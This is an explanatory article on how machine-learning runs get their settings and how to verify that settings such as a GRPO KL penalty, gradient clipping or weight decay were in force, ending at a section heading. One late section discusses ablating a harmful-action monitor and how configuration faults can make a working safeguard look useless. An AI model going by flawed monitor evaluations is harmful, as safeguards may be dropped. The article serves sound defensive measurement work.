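# Recording and verifying the settings of machine-learning experiments

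## How a machine-learning run gets its settings

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. A *run* is one execution of a machine-learning program, together with its inputs and outputs. A training run takes in data, code and often an existing model, and produces new weights and a log of measurements. An evaluation run gives a model questions or tasks and scores its answers, without changing the weights. Researchers rarely learn much from a single run, so they compare several. A common comparison is the *ablation*, which compares runs with and without one part of a method to measure what that part contributes.

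Such a comparison means something only if people know how the runs' settings differed. A *setting* is any choice, made by a person or supplied by the software, that can change what a run computes. The most familiar settings are *hyperparameters*, numbers that control training but are not learned during it, such as the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights. Other settings switch a *component* of the method on or off, such as a penalty, a data filter, a monitor, or gradient clipping, which caps the size of any one adjustment. A number can also act as a switch, since multiplying a penalty by zero turns it off.

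A run's settings also include the versions of its data and code and its environment, which includes the software library versions, the arithmetic precision, and the type and number of processors. In *EMMM*, Idowu, Strüber and Berger drew up a common scheme of what 17 experiment-tracking tools store about a run. It covers datasets, code, parameters, results, and how the experimenter split the data for training and testing. That split often depends on a random seed (the starting number for a random number generator) and is hard to recover without it. For an evaluation run, the settings also include the wording of the prompts, the tools and network access available to the model, and the program that scores it.

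### The sources of one value

The coefficient of a KL penalty is a good example because this one number determines whether the run has a KL penalty at all. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the model in training has moved from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training began. A KL penalty multiplies that distance by the coefficient, often written β or `beta`, and subtracts the product from the quantity that training tries to increase, which discourages the model from drifting away from the reference copy.

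One method that can include this penalty is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The program samples several answers to the same question, scores each, and shifts the model towards the answers that scored above the group's average. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, training tries to raise

(share of the answer's above-average score) − β · D, where D = r − ln r − 1

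and r is the probability that the reference copy gives to the token divided by the probability that the model now gives to it. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the model now gives it 0.4, then r is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. With β at 0.04 the deduction is about 0.008. With β at zero there is no deduction, however far the model drifts.

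If nobody sets β, it takes the library's default value. In version 0.22.1 of TRL, an open-source training library, the default is 0.0, "meaning that the KL divergence term is not used", according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. Hugging Face explains that several studies had found the term inessential for GRPO and that leaving it out had become common practice. The same page for version 0.14.0 gives a default of 0.04. Both versions of the page open with a short starter script that doesn't mention β. A team that wrote such a script under the old version and later upgraded would lose its KL penalty without changing its own code. The default also differs between libraries. EasyDeL's is 0.04, while Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives 0.0 and adds that the program does not load the reference model at this value, which saves memory and time.

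Defaults matter so much because there are so many of them. The configuration object for GRPO in TRL 0.14.0 takes about 140 parameters, and only the output folder lacks a default. An experimenter can therefore start a run by setting that one value and leaving the rest at their defaults.

Most projects set some values explicitly. One example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β = 0.001 directly in the script. As a project grows, people tend to move such values from the script into a *configuration file*, often in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. Runway's *Stop Writing YAML* describes this step and its drawback, which is that every change to the file's structure requires a matching change in the script. Someone who wants to try one different value can type it on the *command line*, after the program's name, without editing the file. *Environment variables*, named values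 that the operating system passes to every program started in a session, can also supply settings. TRL's GRPO trainer, for instance, uses a standard network address and port for its text-generation engine unless environment variables supply others. Finally, *code* can change a value during the run.

To see how the five sources combine, suppose a team has written its own launch program on top of TRL 0.22.1, and the program reads the sources in the order the table lists them.

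| Source | What it contains | β after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Library default | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Configuration file | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Command line | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Environment variable | 0, left over from last week's test | 0 |
| Code during the run | 0.01 from step 1,000 onwards | 0 at first, 0.01 from step 1,000 |

Someone who opens the configuration file will conclude that the run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, a value the run never used. The file holds the declared configuration. The merged values at the start of the run are the resolved configuration, and the values the program then applied at each step are the effective configuration. Each program's developers choose the order of merging. Many programs rank a typed flag above an environment variable, and under that order the same five inputs would have started the run at 0.001.

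It is not unusual for settings to change during a run. MaxEnt-GRPO's *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo* contains options that rescale another coefficient, the weight of a bonus for varied output, according to the KL divergence measured so far. Another option drops the bonus for any batch of data in which the divergence passes a threshold. With the rescaling options on, the configuration file gives only the coefficient's starting value. The same library can also update the reference model during training, as can EasyDeL. In that case β may stay at 0.04 throughout the run while the reference model it keeps the trained model close to changes.

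### How a value gets lost

A value in the configuration file can also fail to reach the run. Suppose the file contains the line `kl_beta: 0.04`, but the program uses the name `beta` for this setting. If the program passes every line to TRL's configuration object, which accepts only the parameters on its list, Python raises an error and the run stops. Some programs instead look up a fixed set of names and ignore any others. Such a program finds no `beta`, uses the default of zero and trains without the penalty, giving no error even though the file still shows 0.04.

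Tolerance of this kind is often deliberate. In TRL, a user who writes a custom reward function (the code that scores each answer) must make it accept every dataset column as a named argument, and Hugging Face recommends a catch-all argument as the easiest way to do this. The catch-all prevents many needless errors, but it also hides mistakes. If the function has an optional length limit and somebody misspells the name of the column that holds the limit, the catch-all accepts the misspelled column and the function runs with no limit.

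The same documentation contains a harmless naming mismatch. A sample launch script for training a very large model on several machines passes the generation server's address as `--server_ip`, but the Python program below it defines the option as `--vllm_server_host`, with an empty default. Python's standard parser stops at an unrecognized flag, so anyone who copies the example gets an error message and can fix it quickly. In the parser's tolerant mode, the program would have continued with the empty address.

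### Names, spreadsheets and hundreds of runs

People usually tell runs apart by a name, such as "with KL penalty", or by a spreadsheet with a few columns for the settings they were varying, rather than by reading 140 parameters. This is sensible, because a name fits in a chart legend, colleagues can understand it, and it identifies the one difference its author cared about. But the name is free text. In TRL it is another optional parameter, `run_name`, and the software does not link it to β.

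With five runs, a careful person can remember which facts go with which names, but projects are often much larger. In *Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools*, Idowu, Osman and colleagues asked 81 practitioners for the largest number of runs they had done in one project; 31% answered between 50 and 100, and 23% answered more than 100. Most respondents used specialised tools to track their runs. About two dozen did not, and of these, 44% relied on the version-control system Git and 35% on naming conventions for files and folders. They reported overwriting important files without noticing, and said their improvised methods worked less well as the number of runs grew.

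The same researchers also tested how well people can answer questions about their own runs. Fifteen software-engineering students trained a series of small models under three arrangements: with Neptune, a tracking tool with a web dashboard; with DVC, a tracking tool operated by typed commands; and with no tracking tool, only their own methods, such as spreadsheets and file names. They then answered factual questions, such as which run had the lowest error and which data features the best run had used. With no tool, 48% of their answers were wrong, even though they had only just done the work and it involved only a dozen or so runs. The error rate was 29% with DVC and 7% with Neptune. The difference between Neptune and no tool is statistically significant, but the difference between DVC and no tool is not, and the sample was small. The experiment measured whether people can find what they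 recorded, and did not test the harder case of an entry that is easy to find but false.

### Repeating a result and auditing a record

Idowu and colleagues list reproducibility and auditability as separate concerns of experiment-tracking tools, and either is possible without the other. Reproducing a result means running the program again and getting the same outcome, or one close enough. Auditing a record means checking whether its statements about a run are true.

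The starter script for TRL 0.14.0 contains an error that rerunning it would never have exposed. In a comment, its programmer describes the reward function as one that favours answers close to 20 characters long, but the function returns the distance between the answer's length and 20. An answer of exactly 20 characters therefore gets zero, the worst possible score, and an answer of 200 characters gets 180. Since GRPO trains a model towards higher rewards, every repetition of the run will train the model away from the length named in the comment. Somebody could find the error by comparing the comment with the code, or by looking at the answers and wondering why they are so long. The script was a toy example, so the error did no damage, and the starter script for version 0.22.1 has a different reward function.

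Conversely, a team may describe a run with complete accuracy and still fail to repeat it, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow over a long training run. An auditor could pass such a record even though no second run matches the first.

### Configuration debt and the conference checklists

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, introduced the term *configuration debt* for the trouble with settings. The term extends "technical debt", an older software-engineering metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts create later. In a mature system, they wrote, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, and each line is a chance for a mistake, yet researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought. In their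 examples, the system logged one input incorrectly for a few days in September, and another input does not exist for data before a certain date. They also coined the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", under which a change to any one setting may alter the effect of the others, so a wrong entry for one setting can also mislead people about the effects of other settings.

Sculley and colleagues wanted it to be easy to see how two models' configurations differ and to verify basic facts about a configuration automatically. They also wanted a way to detect unused settings. The misspelled `kl_beta` is one such setting. The paper draws on its authors' experience at one company and offers no measurements, so it does not show how common these faults are.

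Conferences have asked authors about their settings to make results easier to reproduce. By 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was asking authors whether they had specified all the training details, and wanted instructions with the exact command and environment needed to run the code. It accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. For its 2021 meeting, NAACL, a conference on language processing, used a *Reproducibility Checklist* to ask for the software dependencies, the computing infrastructure and, where authors had searched over hyperparameters, the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

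The current NeurIPS checklist (2026) has sixteen items, and the organisers reject without review any paper that omits it. For item 6, which covers settings, authors state whether the paper specifies all the training and test details "necessary to understand the results", including data splits, hyperparameters, how they chose them, and the type of optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights). The full details may be in the code, an appendix or supplementary material. Item 5 calls for open access to data and code, with the exact command and environment, though NeurIPS does not require authors to release code. Item 8 covers the type of processor, the memory and the running time. Its guidelines call for authors to report the compute used for each run and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed attempts. Authors answer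 each item with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

These items test how complete a description is. NeurIPS gives its reviewers a similar standard for clarity: a superbly written paper contains enough information for an expert reader to reproduce its results. The exact command and environment, where authors supply them, could let a determined outsider discover that a stated setting was wrong. But no item requires authors to show that the program applied the settings they list. An author who mistakenly believes that the KL penalty was on can answer "yes" to item 6 in good faith, print 0.04 in the appendix and satisfy the checklist.

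## What it means for a setting to be in force

An author who doubts a setting reported as 0.04 in an appendix can check it against the run's name, the configuration file, the values the program printed at startup, and the training itself. These can disagree because each is evidence about a different thing.

### Label, declared, resolved and effective

The *label*, such as "with KL penalty", describes what people believe the run was. The *declared configuration* is what the experimenter wrote down for the program to read, and the *resolved configuration* is the single set of values left after merging. The *effective configuration* is the values the program actually applied and the share of the run in which it applied them. Anyone can print the first three, but the effective configuration has to be measured because it depends on what the program did.

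When a run's label doesn't match its declared configuration, the cause is usually copying. For example, a researcher reuses last week's launch script, sets β to zero for the comparison run and forgets to change the name. Comparing the name with the configuration file reveals the mistake, provided someone saved the file as it was at launch.

Faults in merging make the resolved configuration differ from the declared one. The misspelled `kl_beta` and the leftover environment variable were faults of this kind, and so is a wrong belief about a default. R Documentation's *Implements AdamW algorithm*, a manual page for a common training method, gives the default for `weight_decay` as 0.01 where it shows how to call the function, and as 0 where it explains the argument. Someone who wants no weight decay may trust the explanation and leave the argument out, but if the call is accurate, the run gets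 0.01. The experimenter's file won't show this because it doesn't mention the setting, but a list of values that the program writes out after merging will.

The resolved and effective configurations differ when the program has the right value but doesn't apply it as intended. The *Adam* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, warns of one way this can happen. A program that resumes an interrupted run loads the optimizer's saved state, which includes its learning rates. It also creates a scheduler, the object that changes the learning rate during training. If the program loads the state first, creating the scheduler overwrites the loaded rates. A list of settings printed between those two steps would be accurate at that moment but wrong for all the training that followed. To catch this, the experimenter has to measure something during training, such as the optimizer's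 learning rate at each step or, better, how far the weights move.

### A counterfactual definition and four hard cases

One natural definition, based on the effective configuration, is that a setting is in force if giving it another value would have changed the computation. This is less precise than it looks, but it explains what is wrong with `kl_beta: 0.04`, since changing the value to 4 or 400 would make no difference. It also suits ablations, which can measure a component's contribution only if the switch for that component affects the computation.

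Gradient clipping shows why the definition of "in force" has to say that *some* other value of the setting would have changed the computation. The gradient is a list of numbers giving how the model's error would change with each weight, and training uses it to decide the next adjustment to the weights. A common form of clipping sets a threshold c and, whenever the gradient's length exceeds c, multiplies the gradient by c divided by that length. If c is 1.0 and the longest gradient in the whole run has length 0.7, the program compares the length with c at every step but never changes the gradient. Raising c to 2.0 or removing clipping would have produced the same weights, but lowering c to 0.5 would have changed them. Under this definition, the clipping was in force, although it was never binding.

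Now suppose the programmer forgot to call the clipping function. The weights again match those of an unclipped run, but this time no threshold would make a difference. An ablation cannot distinguish this case from one where clipping was applied but never changed a gradient, because the curves with and without clipping coincide in both. If clipping was applied, the run did not need a threshold of 1.0, and a sudden large gradient would have been clipped. The run had no such protection if clipping was off, and the comparison is not evidence about clipping.

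Redundant safeguards cause a similar problem. An evaluation may block a model's internet access with both a firewall and a machine that has no route to the outside network. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still blocks access, so a careless tester would conclude that neither was in force. Testing each safeguard with the other removed avoids this mistake.

A penalty can be in force for one part of a computation and not for another. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the KL penalty with β at 0.04, the program computes the divergence D, deducts the penalty and logs the deduction, but a programmer has cut off the gradient of D, perhaps to save memory. The training software then treats D as a constant, so the penalty has no effect on the weights. Raising β to 0.4 would make the logged deduction ten times as large but leave the trained model unchanged. Someone who tests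 the setting by watching the log will wrongly conclude that the penalty affects training.

A run may also use a different setting from the one requested because the hardware doesn't support it. Nvidia's NVFP4 format, for example, stores each number in 4 bits. According to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips can multiply numbers in this format directly. The older H100 cannot. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that on an H100 the text-generation library vLLM expands NVFP4 weights to BF16, a 16-bit format, when it loads them. Verma also reports that one run planned for NVFP4 kept the NVFP4 label although it used a different format.

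When a model loaded from an NVFP4 file runs on an H100, its weights keep the rounding from their conversion to 4 bits. Choosing the NVFP4 file over the 16-bit original therefore still changes the model's answers, so NVFP4 passes the counterfactual test. But the H100 does the arithmetic in 16 bits, and the memory saving is lost. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights need 64 gigabytes, compared with about 18 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each. Whether NVFP4 was in force depends on whether the question is about rounding, arithmetic or memory.

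In the last case, a setting applies to only part of a run. For example, eight processors might train one model together, each on its own share of the data, with a filter for personal information active on only one. Because the processors average their gradients, changing that filter would change every weight in the model. The filter therefore passes the test without qualification, even though seven eighths of the data went through unfiltered. Similarly, ten of an evaluation's 200 episodes (separate attempts at a task) might run on a machine without the network block.

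How much such gaps matter depends on the claim. A KL penalty applied at 95% of the training steps probably had most of its intended effect. "No internet access" is a claim about every episode, so a single exception makes it false. The same is true of a promise that graders (the programs or models that score outputs during training) never receive a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer).

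### Value, point of application and scope

An entry such as "β = 0.04" or "clipping: on" is incomplete. A full statement of a setting includes its *value*, its *point of application* (what the value acts on) and its *scope* (the steps, weights, devices or episodes it covers). A setting is *in force* if the running computation applies the stated value at the stated point throughout the stated scope.

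The counterfactual then tests whether a setting meets this definition. If no other value would have changed what happened at any point within the scope, the setting is not in force. A setting can pass this test and still have the wrong value, because the test shows only that the setting affects the computation. For example, a program that mistakenly divides β by 100 before using it would pass.

Two programs can both work correctly but apply the KL penalty in different places. Some programs include it in the training objective, where it needs a gradient. Others subtract it from each answer's score, where it needs no gradient because training already shifts the model towards answers with higher scores. A cut-off gradient is therefore a fault in the first kind of program but normal in the second. Verma's template for a run record has separate fields for where the penalty is applied, which formula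 estimates the divergence, and the coefficient.

The name of a number format can also be ambiguous. "FP8", an 8-bit format, can mean that the program converts the weights once at load, stores the model's working memory of earlier text in 8 bits, does the multiplications in 8 bits, or uses the format only in the copy of the model that generates training answers. Verma therefore records the method separately from the model copy's role, which can be training, generating answers for training, acting as a teacher whose outputs the trained model imitates, or serving users. An error in the generating copy does not directly affect the gradients, but it changes the answers the model learns from.

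A setting often applies to only part of a model. PyTorch lets a user divide the weights into groups and give each its own settings. The example in its documentation has one group with a weight decay of 0 and another with 0.5, so the run has no single weight decay. When a run resumes from a saved state, PyTorch matches the saved groups to the model's weights by position rather than by name. If the layers have been reordered since the save, PyTorch could apply one layer's decay to another.

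Even an option for saving memory can change the scope of another setting. Before each step, a training program clears the old gradients, which PyTorch deletes by default instead of setting to zero. According to the documentation, the optimizer skips a weight with no gradient but carries out the step for a weight whose gradient is zero. If a layer takes part in only one batch in ten, weight decay may apply to it on a tenth of the steps when gradients are deleted, but on every step when they are set to zero, even though `weight_decay` has the same value in both runs.

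Settings can also change when people stop a run, update the code and continue. Two of the training runs in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) were stopped and resumed from an exact saved state. Their records include where each stretch of execution began and ended, and what changed in the implementation. When the researchers could not recover a detail of an older run, they recorded it as unknown rather than guessing from the nearest version of the code. This limits what anyone can claim about the run, but it is better than a plausible entry that might be false.

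### Objections to the counterfactual test

One training step is usually enough to show whether a setting has any connection to the update, so engineers rarely need to repeat a month of training for each of 140 settings. An engineer takes a saved copy of the weights and one batch of data, fixes the random seeds, computes the next update with the setting at two different values, and compares the results. Such an intervention test can take minutes. It provides evidence about only that step, so a threshold that matters only during rare spikes, or a β that changes at step 1,000, also requires a log of the whole run.

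A deeper worry is that nearly every setting changes something. Changing the run name changes the folder where the results are saved. PyTorch's Adam has a `foreach` option that selects a faster implementation of the same algorithm. If it rounds the last digits differently, the differences can grow over thousands of steps until models trained with and without it give noticeably different outputs. Taken literally, the definition would count nearly every setting as in force, so it would barely distinguish between settings.

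Stating where a setting is applied removes most of this difficulty, because it yields a definite prediction. Halving the threshold should halve the length of a gradient that was already above it, and doubling β should double the push towards the reference copy. Rounding noise does neither. These effects are easy to distinguish from noise when measured at the point of application, but much harder to distinguish in the model's final score, because thousands of later steps have amplified the noise by then.

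A setting that few people would mention in a label can still change an experiment's conclusion. Verma found that computing a KL divergence in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic changed the result enough to reverse a decision about whether a model had passed a check. It therefore makes sense to record far more settings than one intends to test.

### A learning rate of zero that kept training

The gap between resolved and effective values is clearest in a small program submitted as a bug report for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed reports about Keras, the library's simplified interface, and found 77 reproducible bugs that made programs behave wrongly without a crash or an error message. They classed 20.8% of these bugs as "wrong parameter setting" and used this report, issue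 31324, as their example.

The program trains a single weight, starting at 1.0. The error is the square of the weight, so training should push the weight towards zero. The optimizer, Adam, receives its learning rate as a variable containing 0.1. After one step the weight is 0.90. The user then assigns 0.0 to the variable and runs ten more steps. A learning rate of zero makes every adjustment zero, so the weight should stay at 0.90. Instead it falls to 0.80, then 0.70, and the last value printed is about 0.005. The program prints a learning rate of 0.0 next to each of these values.

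The change in the weight shows which learning rate was in use. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so its first step is almost exactly as long as the learning rate, and the drop from 1.0 to 0.90 fits a rate of 0.1. Calculating the second step by hand at the same rate gives a new weight of 0.8004, which matches the program's output to four decimal places. The change to zero therefore did not affect the update, and the printed 0.0 was the value of the user's variable rather than the rate used in training.

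A careless counterfactual test would not have revealed this fault. Starting the program with 0.2 in the variable would have doubled the length of the first step, but that shows only that the setting works as an initial value. The fault was in when each value applied, since 0.1 was in force for all eleven steps and 0.0 for none.

Tambon and colleagues describe the issue but don't give a cause. The program wraps its training step in `tf.function`, which turns Python code into "Python-independent dataflow graphs", according to TensorFlow's *Better performance with tf.function*. If a number enters such a graph as a constant, later changes to the Python variable it came from don't affect it. That would explain the output, but so would an optimizer that copied the number when the program created the optimizer.

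The researchers acknowledge that this could be called either a bug or a misuse. They write that good practice is to use a scheduler, so the mistake could be the user's. keras-gym's *Source code for tensorflow.python.keras.optimizer_v2.adam*, a copy of the relevant TensorFlow file, gives some support to that view. It lists the acceptable learning rates as a tensor (an array of numbers), a plain number, a schedule, or a function that returns the value, and doesn't mention a variable. But the library accepted the variable without a warning, and no documentation forbade it. The study also included only reports that TensorFlow's developers had acknowledged as bugs and that had a fix. The question of blame makes little difference to the reliability of the record, because the printout was misleading either way.

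The researchers rated the issue 3 on a four-level impact scale, the level for bugs that affect a model's inner workings but have little or no effect on its outputs. One of the 103 developers they surveyed objected that a bad learning rate can make training unstable and belongs at level 4. The objection is fair, because someone who lowers the rate late in training to help the model settle would get a different model if the change didn't take effect.

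In the forum thread *Massive performance impact with "run_eagerly=True"*, a user describes related behaviour in a loss weight, which their program updated after every pass through the data but which never changed inside the training step. Forcing TensorFlow to execute the Python code directly fixed the problem but doubled the running time. In *Update learning rate in concrate api*, by contrast, a user passes a variable to Adam much as in issue 31324 and reports that this solved their problem. Both are unverified reports by individuals. If the second is right, though, the same lines of code fail in 2.0.0-beta1, the version from the bug report, and work in another version, so a record of this setting is incomplete without the library version.

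### One name for several kinds of weight decay

In issue 31324, the printed value was wrong. Two runs can have different weight decay settings even when every file and log shows the same, correct value.

Weight decay pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step, which discourages the model from relying on very large weights. There are two ways to do it. One is an *L2 penalty*, which adds half of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error, and so adds λθ to the gradient of each weight θ. The other shrinks the weight directly, by multiplying it by a number just below one. In plain gradient descent with learning rate α these come to the same thing, because

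θ − α(g + λθ) = (1 − αλ)θ − αg

where g is the gradient of the error without the penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, attribute the loose naming to this equivalence: popular libraries call the L2 penalty "weight decay".

The equivalence fails for Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. With η as the learning rate and ε as a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the two updates are:

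- Adam with an L2 penalty: θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of (g + λθ) and of its square.
- AdamW: θ ← θ − ηλθ − η · m / (√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of g and of its square.

Adam divides the gradient of the L2 penalty by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less and weights with small gradients shrink more. AdamW applies the decay outside this division and shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimizer scales the gradients of different weights differently, no single L2 coefficient can reproduce direct decay, so a user cannot convert one setting into the other by changing its value.

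MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* (2022) contains another variant, DecoupledAdamW, which shrinks weights by λ instead of by λ times the learning rate. The decay still follows the learning rate's schedule, so it weakens when the schedule lowers the rate. DecoupledAdamW is closer to the formula in Loshchilov and Hutter's paper than PyTorch's AdamW is. The table shows approximately how far each optimizer pulls a weight of 1.0 towards zero in one step, calculated from the formulas with `weight_decay` at 0.01 and a constant learning rate of 0.001.

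| Optimizer | Typical gradient 10 | Typical gradient 0.1 | Gradient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (PyTorch) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| DecoupledAdamW (MosaicML) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At this learning rate, DecoupledAdamW shrinks weights a thousand times as fast as AdamW. After 100 steps of decay alone, a weight of 1 would fall to about 0.37 under MosaicML's optimizer and 0.999 under PyTorch's. MosaicML lowered the default weight decay to 0.00001 for this reason, and its program logs a warning for any value of 0.001 or more, so users should notice at least this mix-up.

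If the error gives a weight no gradient, Adam averages only the penalty λθ, and dividing that average by its own size cancels λ. The weight then moves by the full learning rate whether λ is 0.01 or 0.001, and stops moving only if λ is zero. A test that compared 0.01 with 0.001 would show no difference for such weights, wrongly suggesting that the penalty was off.

These differences affect results. Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, over a grid of learning rates and decay values and under three learning-rate schedules. AdamW did better than Adam with an L2 penalty under all three, and across their experiments they report a relative improvement of 15% in test error. The reason it helps is less certain. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that under Adam with L2 the long-run size and turning speed of the weights depend on the size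 of their gradients, but offers this only as a possible explanation. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) contains another rule, in which λ rises and falls with the learning rate, and reports that it gives more stable weights and better models. An ablation that finds weight decay useless under one of these rules is weak evidence that it is useless under the others.

Documentation has added to the confusion. An older version of PyTorch's *Adam* page said that Adam's L2 penalty followed the changes proposed in Loshchilov and Hutter's paper. In the forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, a reader explains that this sentence made Adam seem essentially the same as AdamW, but that they found an ordinary L2 penalty when they checked the source code.

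The current page describes `weight_decay` correctly and offers an option, `decoupled_weight_decay`, that turns Adam into AdamW. PyTorch's own code for AdamW calls the Adam routine with this option on, so a reader can no longer tell from the optimizer's name which computation a run used. The default weight decay is 0 for Adam, while PyTorch's AdamW page gives 0.01. If a script doesn't set weight decay, changing only the optimizer's name from Adam to AdamW turns it on.

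Running one step with a zero gradient distinguishes the three optimizers in the table. If a weight starts at 1.0, one step of a fresh optimizer with the settings above will change it to about 0.999 under Adam with an L2 penalty, 0.99999 under AdamW and 0.99 under DecoupledAdamW. The gradient must be set to zero rather than deleted, because the optimizer skips weights that have no gradient.

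## How a wrong label hides a disabled component

A team can run an ablation without first running a one-step test. Teams usually train several runs labelled "with" the component and several labelled "without", average the scores in each group, and report the difference as the component's contribution. If some of the labels are wrong, the difference doesn't measure that contribution.

### What the comparison measures

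Suppose a run scores B on average when the component is off and B + D when it is in force. Let p be the share of the "with" runs in which the component really was in force, and q the share of the "without" runs in which it was. The "with" runs then average B + pD and the "without" runs B + qD, apart from chance, so the expected difference is

(B + pD) − (B + qD) = (p − q)D

If every label is right, p is 1, q is 0 and the difference is D. Since p − q always lies between −1 and 1, wrong labels of this kind can shrink an effect or reverse its sign, but on average they cannot exaggerate it.

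Suppose a component adds 4 points to a test score, and an experiment compares five runs with it to five runs without it. Scores from the same kind of run vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two group averages, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(2²/5 + 2²/5), or about 1.26 points.

| What happened | p | q | Expected difference | In standard errors |
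|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Component off in two of the five "with" runs | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Component off in all ten runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component on in all ten runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels swapped | 0 | 1 | −4.0 | −3.2 |

Researchers commonly treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. By that standard, a team with correct labels would find the benefit about 88% of the time. If the component was actually off in two of the runs labelled "with", the chance falls to about 47%, so the team is slightly more likely than not to report no clear effect. If the labels were swapped, the team would usually report that a helpful component does harm.

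In the mixed group in the second row, three runs centre on one score and two on a score 4 points lower, so the group's standard deviation is about 3 instead of 2. Five runs that all had the component would spread that widely about one time in fifteen, so few people would investigate. If somebody works out which two runs lacked the component, the team can move them to the "without" group and compare three runs with seven. The expected difference is then 4 points again, with a standard error of 1.38, so the mistake does almost no harm once the team knows the effective configuration of each run.

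The two rows with a difference of zero have different consequences. If the component was off everywhere, the team misses out on the 4 points it would have added. If it was on everywhere, the team deletes it from the code, expecting no change, and loses 4 points. The team can tell the two cases apart from the scores only if it knows from other work what B should be.

Adding runs makes a false finding of no effect more convincing. With five runs per group, the 95% confidence interval around zero spans about −2.5 to 2.5 points. With fifty, it spans −0.8 to 0.8, which looks like strong evidence that the component adds less than a point.

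Isolated errors distort the comparison much less than a shared one. If one run in twenty in each group is in the wrong state, p is 0.95, q is 0.05 and the expected difference is still 3.6 points. But if all the "with" runs read the same configuration file with the misspelled `kl_beta`, p is zero, and it stays zero when the experiment is repeated with new random seeds, because the new runs have the same misspelling.

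The formula assumes that a component is on or off for a whole run, that its average effect is the same in every run, and that the groups differ in nothing else. Real cases break these assumptions.

### Why nothing looks wrong

A run missing a component usually still finishes on time, saves its weights and prints a falling loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The loss is poor evidence that the run was correct, as Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plumbline*. It shows that the model is fitting the text it receives, but not whether the program prepared the right text, preserved the weights through saving and loading, or carried out each update as specified.

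One paper describes a system that Amazon uses to check training before a long run. The researchers applied it to 13 combinations of a training framework and a recently released model and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. That proportion is high, but the models were new, and few people had yet used their unusual layers and file formats for training.

A run that has lost its KL penalty optimizes reward alone, so it may show a higher reward than a run with the penalty. Somebody comparing dashboards would then take the faulty run for the better one.

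A model's reported loss can also stay perfect while its accuracy drops. Tambon and colleagues reproduce a Keras report in which a user trained a tiny classifier to 100% accuracy and zero loss, saved it, and immediately reloaded it. Accuracy fell to 50%, but the program still printed a loss of zero. The user noticed only because the script measured accuracy again after loading.

*Antalia-2 Mini* (2026), a paper on a small Turkish text-to-speech model, reports a cruder fault that stopped the model's generator from learning. To save time, the training software keeps 16-bit copies of the weights and reuses them within a step. The first calculation in each step ran with gradients switched off, so its copies had no link back to the original weights. The main calculation then reused those copies, and as a result the generator received no gradients.

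The fault lasted for the first 6,000 of 420,000 steps, even though the training loss stayed flat near 2.03 and the same bug had already crashed the first launch with an error about unused parameters. A missing penalty leaves the loss falling normally, so it could easily last a whole project.

People search for bugs when a result surprises them, but a difference near zero often has a plausible explanation. For example, several studies have found that the KL term is not essential for GRPO. A team whose KL penalty was never on will also find that it makes almost no difference, and may well think it has confirmed those studies.

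### When the component is a safeguard

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitor, a program that blocks harmful actions, is worth using. The developer runs a model through 1,000 test episodes labelled "monitor on" and 1,000 labelled "monitor off". Suppose that in a correct experiment, the model would complete a harmful action in 30 episodes without the monitor and in 5 with it.

If a configuration fault kept the monitor off in both groups, both show a rate of about 30 per thousand, and removing the monitor seems harmless. The developer concludes that the monitor stops nothing and removes it from the public product, where it had been working. The rate there rises from 5 to 30 per thousand, although the experiment on file appears to rule out such an increase.

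The reverse fault, leaving the monitor on in both groups, is at least as dangerous. Both groups then show harm in 5 episodes per thousand, and the developer reports that rate for the unmonitored model, when the true rate is 30 per thousand. The developer is then wrong about the model itself as well as the value of the monitor.

Safeguards against rare events are especially hard to judge this way, because even a correct ablation may find no effect. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report of a training run that its developers opened to audit, gives figures for two such safeguards. Gradient clipping with a threshold of 1.0 changed the gradient on 0.16% of steps once training had settled. A second rule skipped five updates whenever the gradient's length exceeded 5, which happened twice in the run, at lengths of 5.78 and 6.88.

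A short ablation of the second rule would most likely have contained no such spike. A null result for this kind of protection means little unless the record also shows that the event it guards against occurred.

### A 4-bit run filed under another format's name

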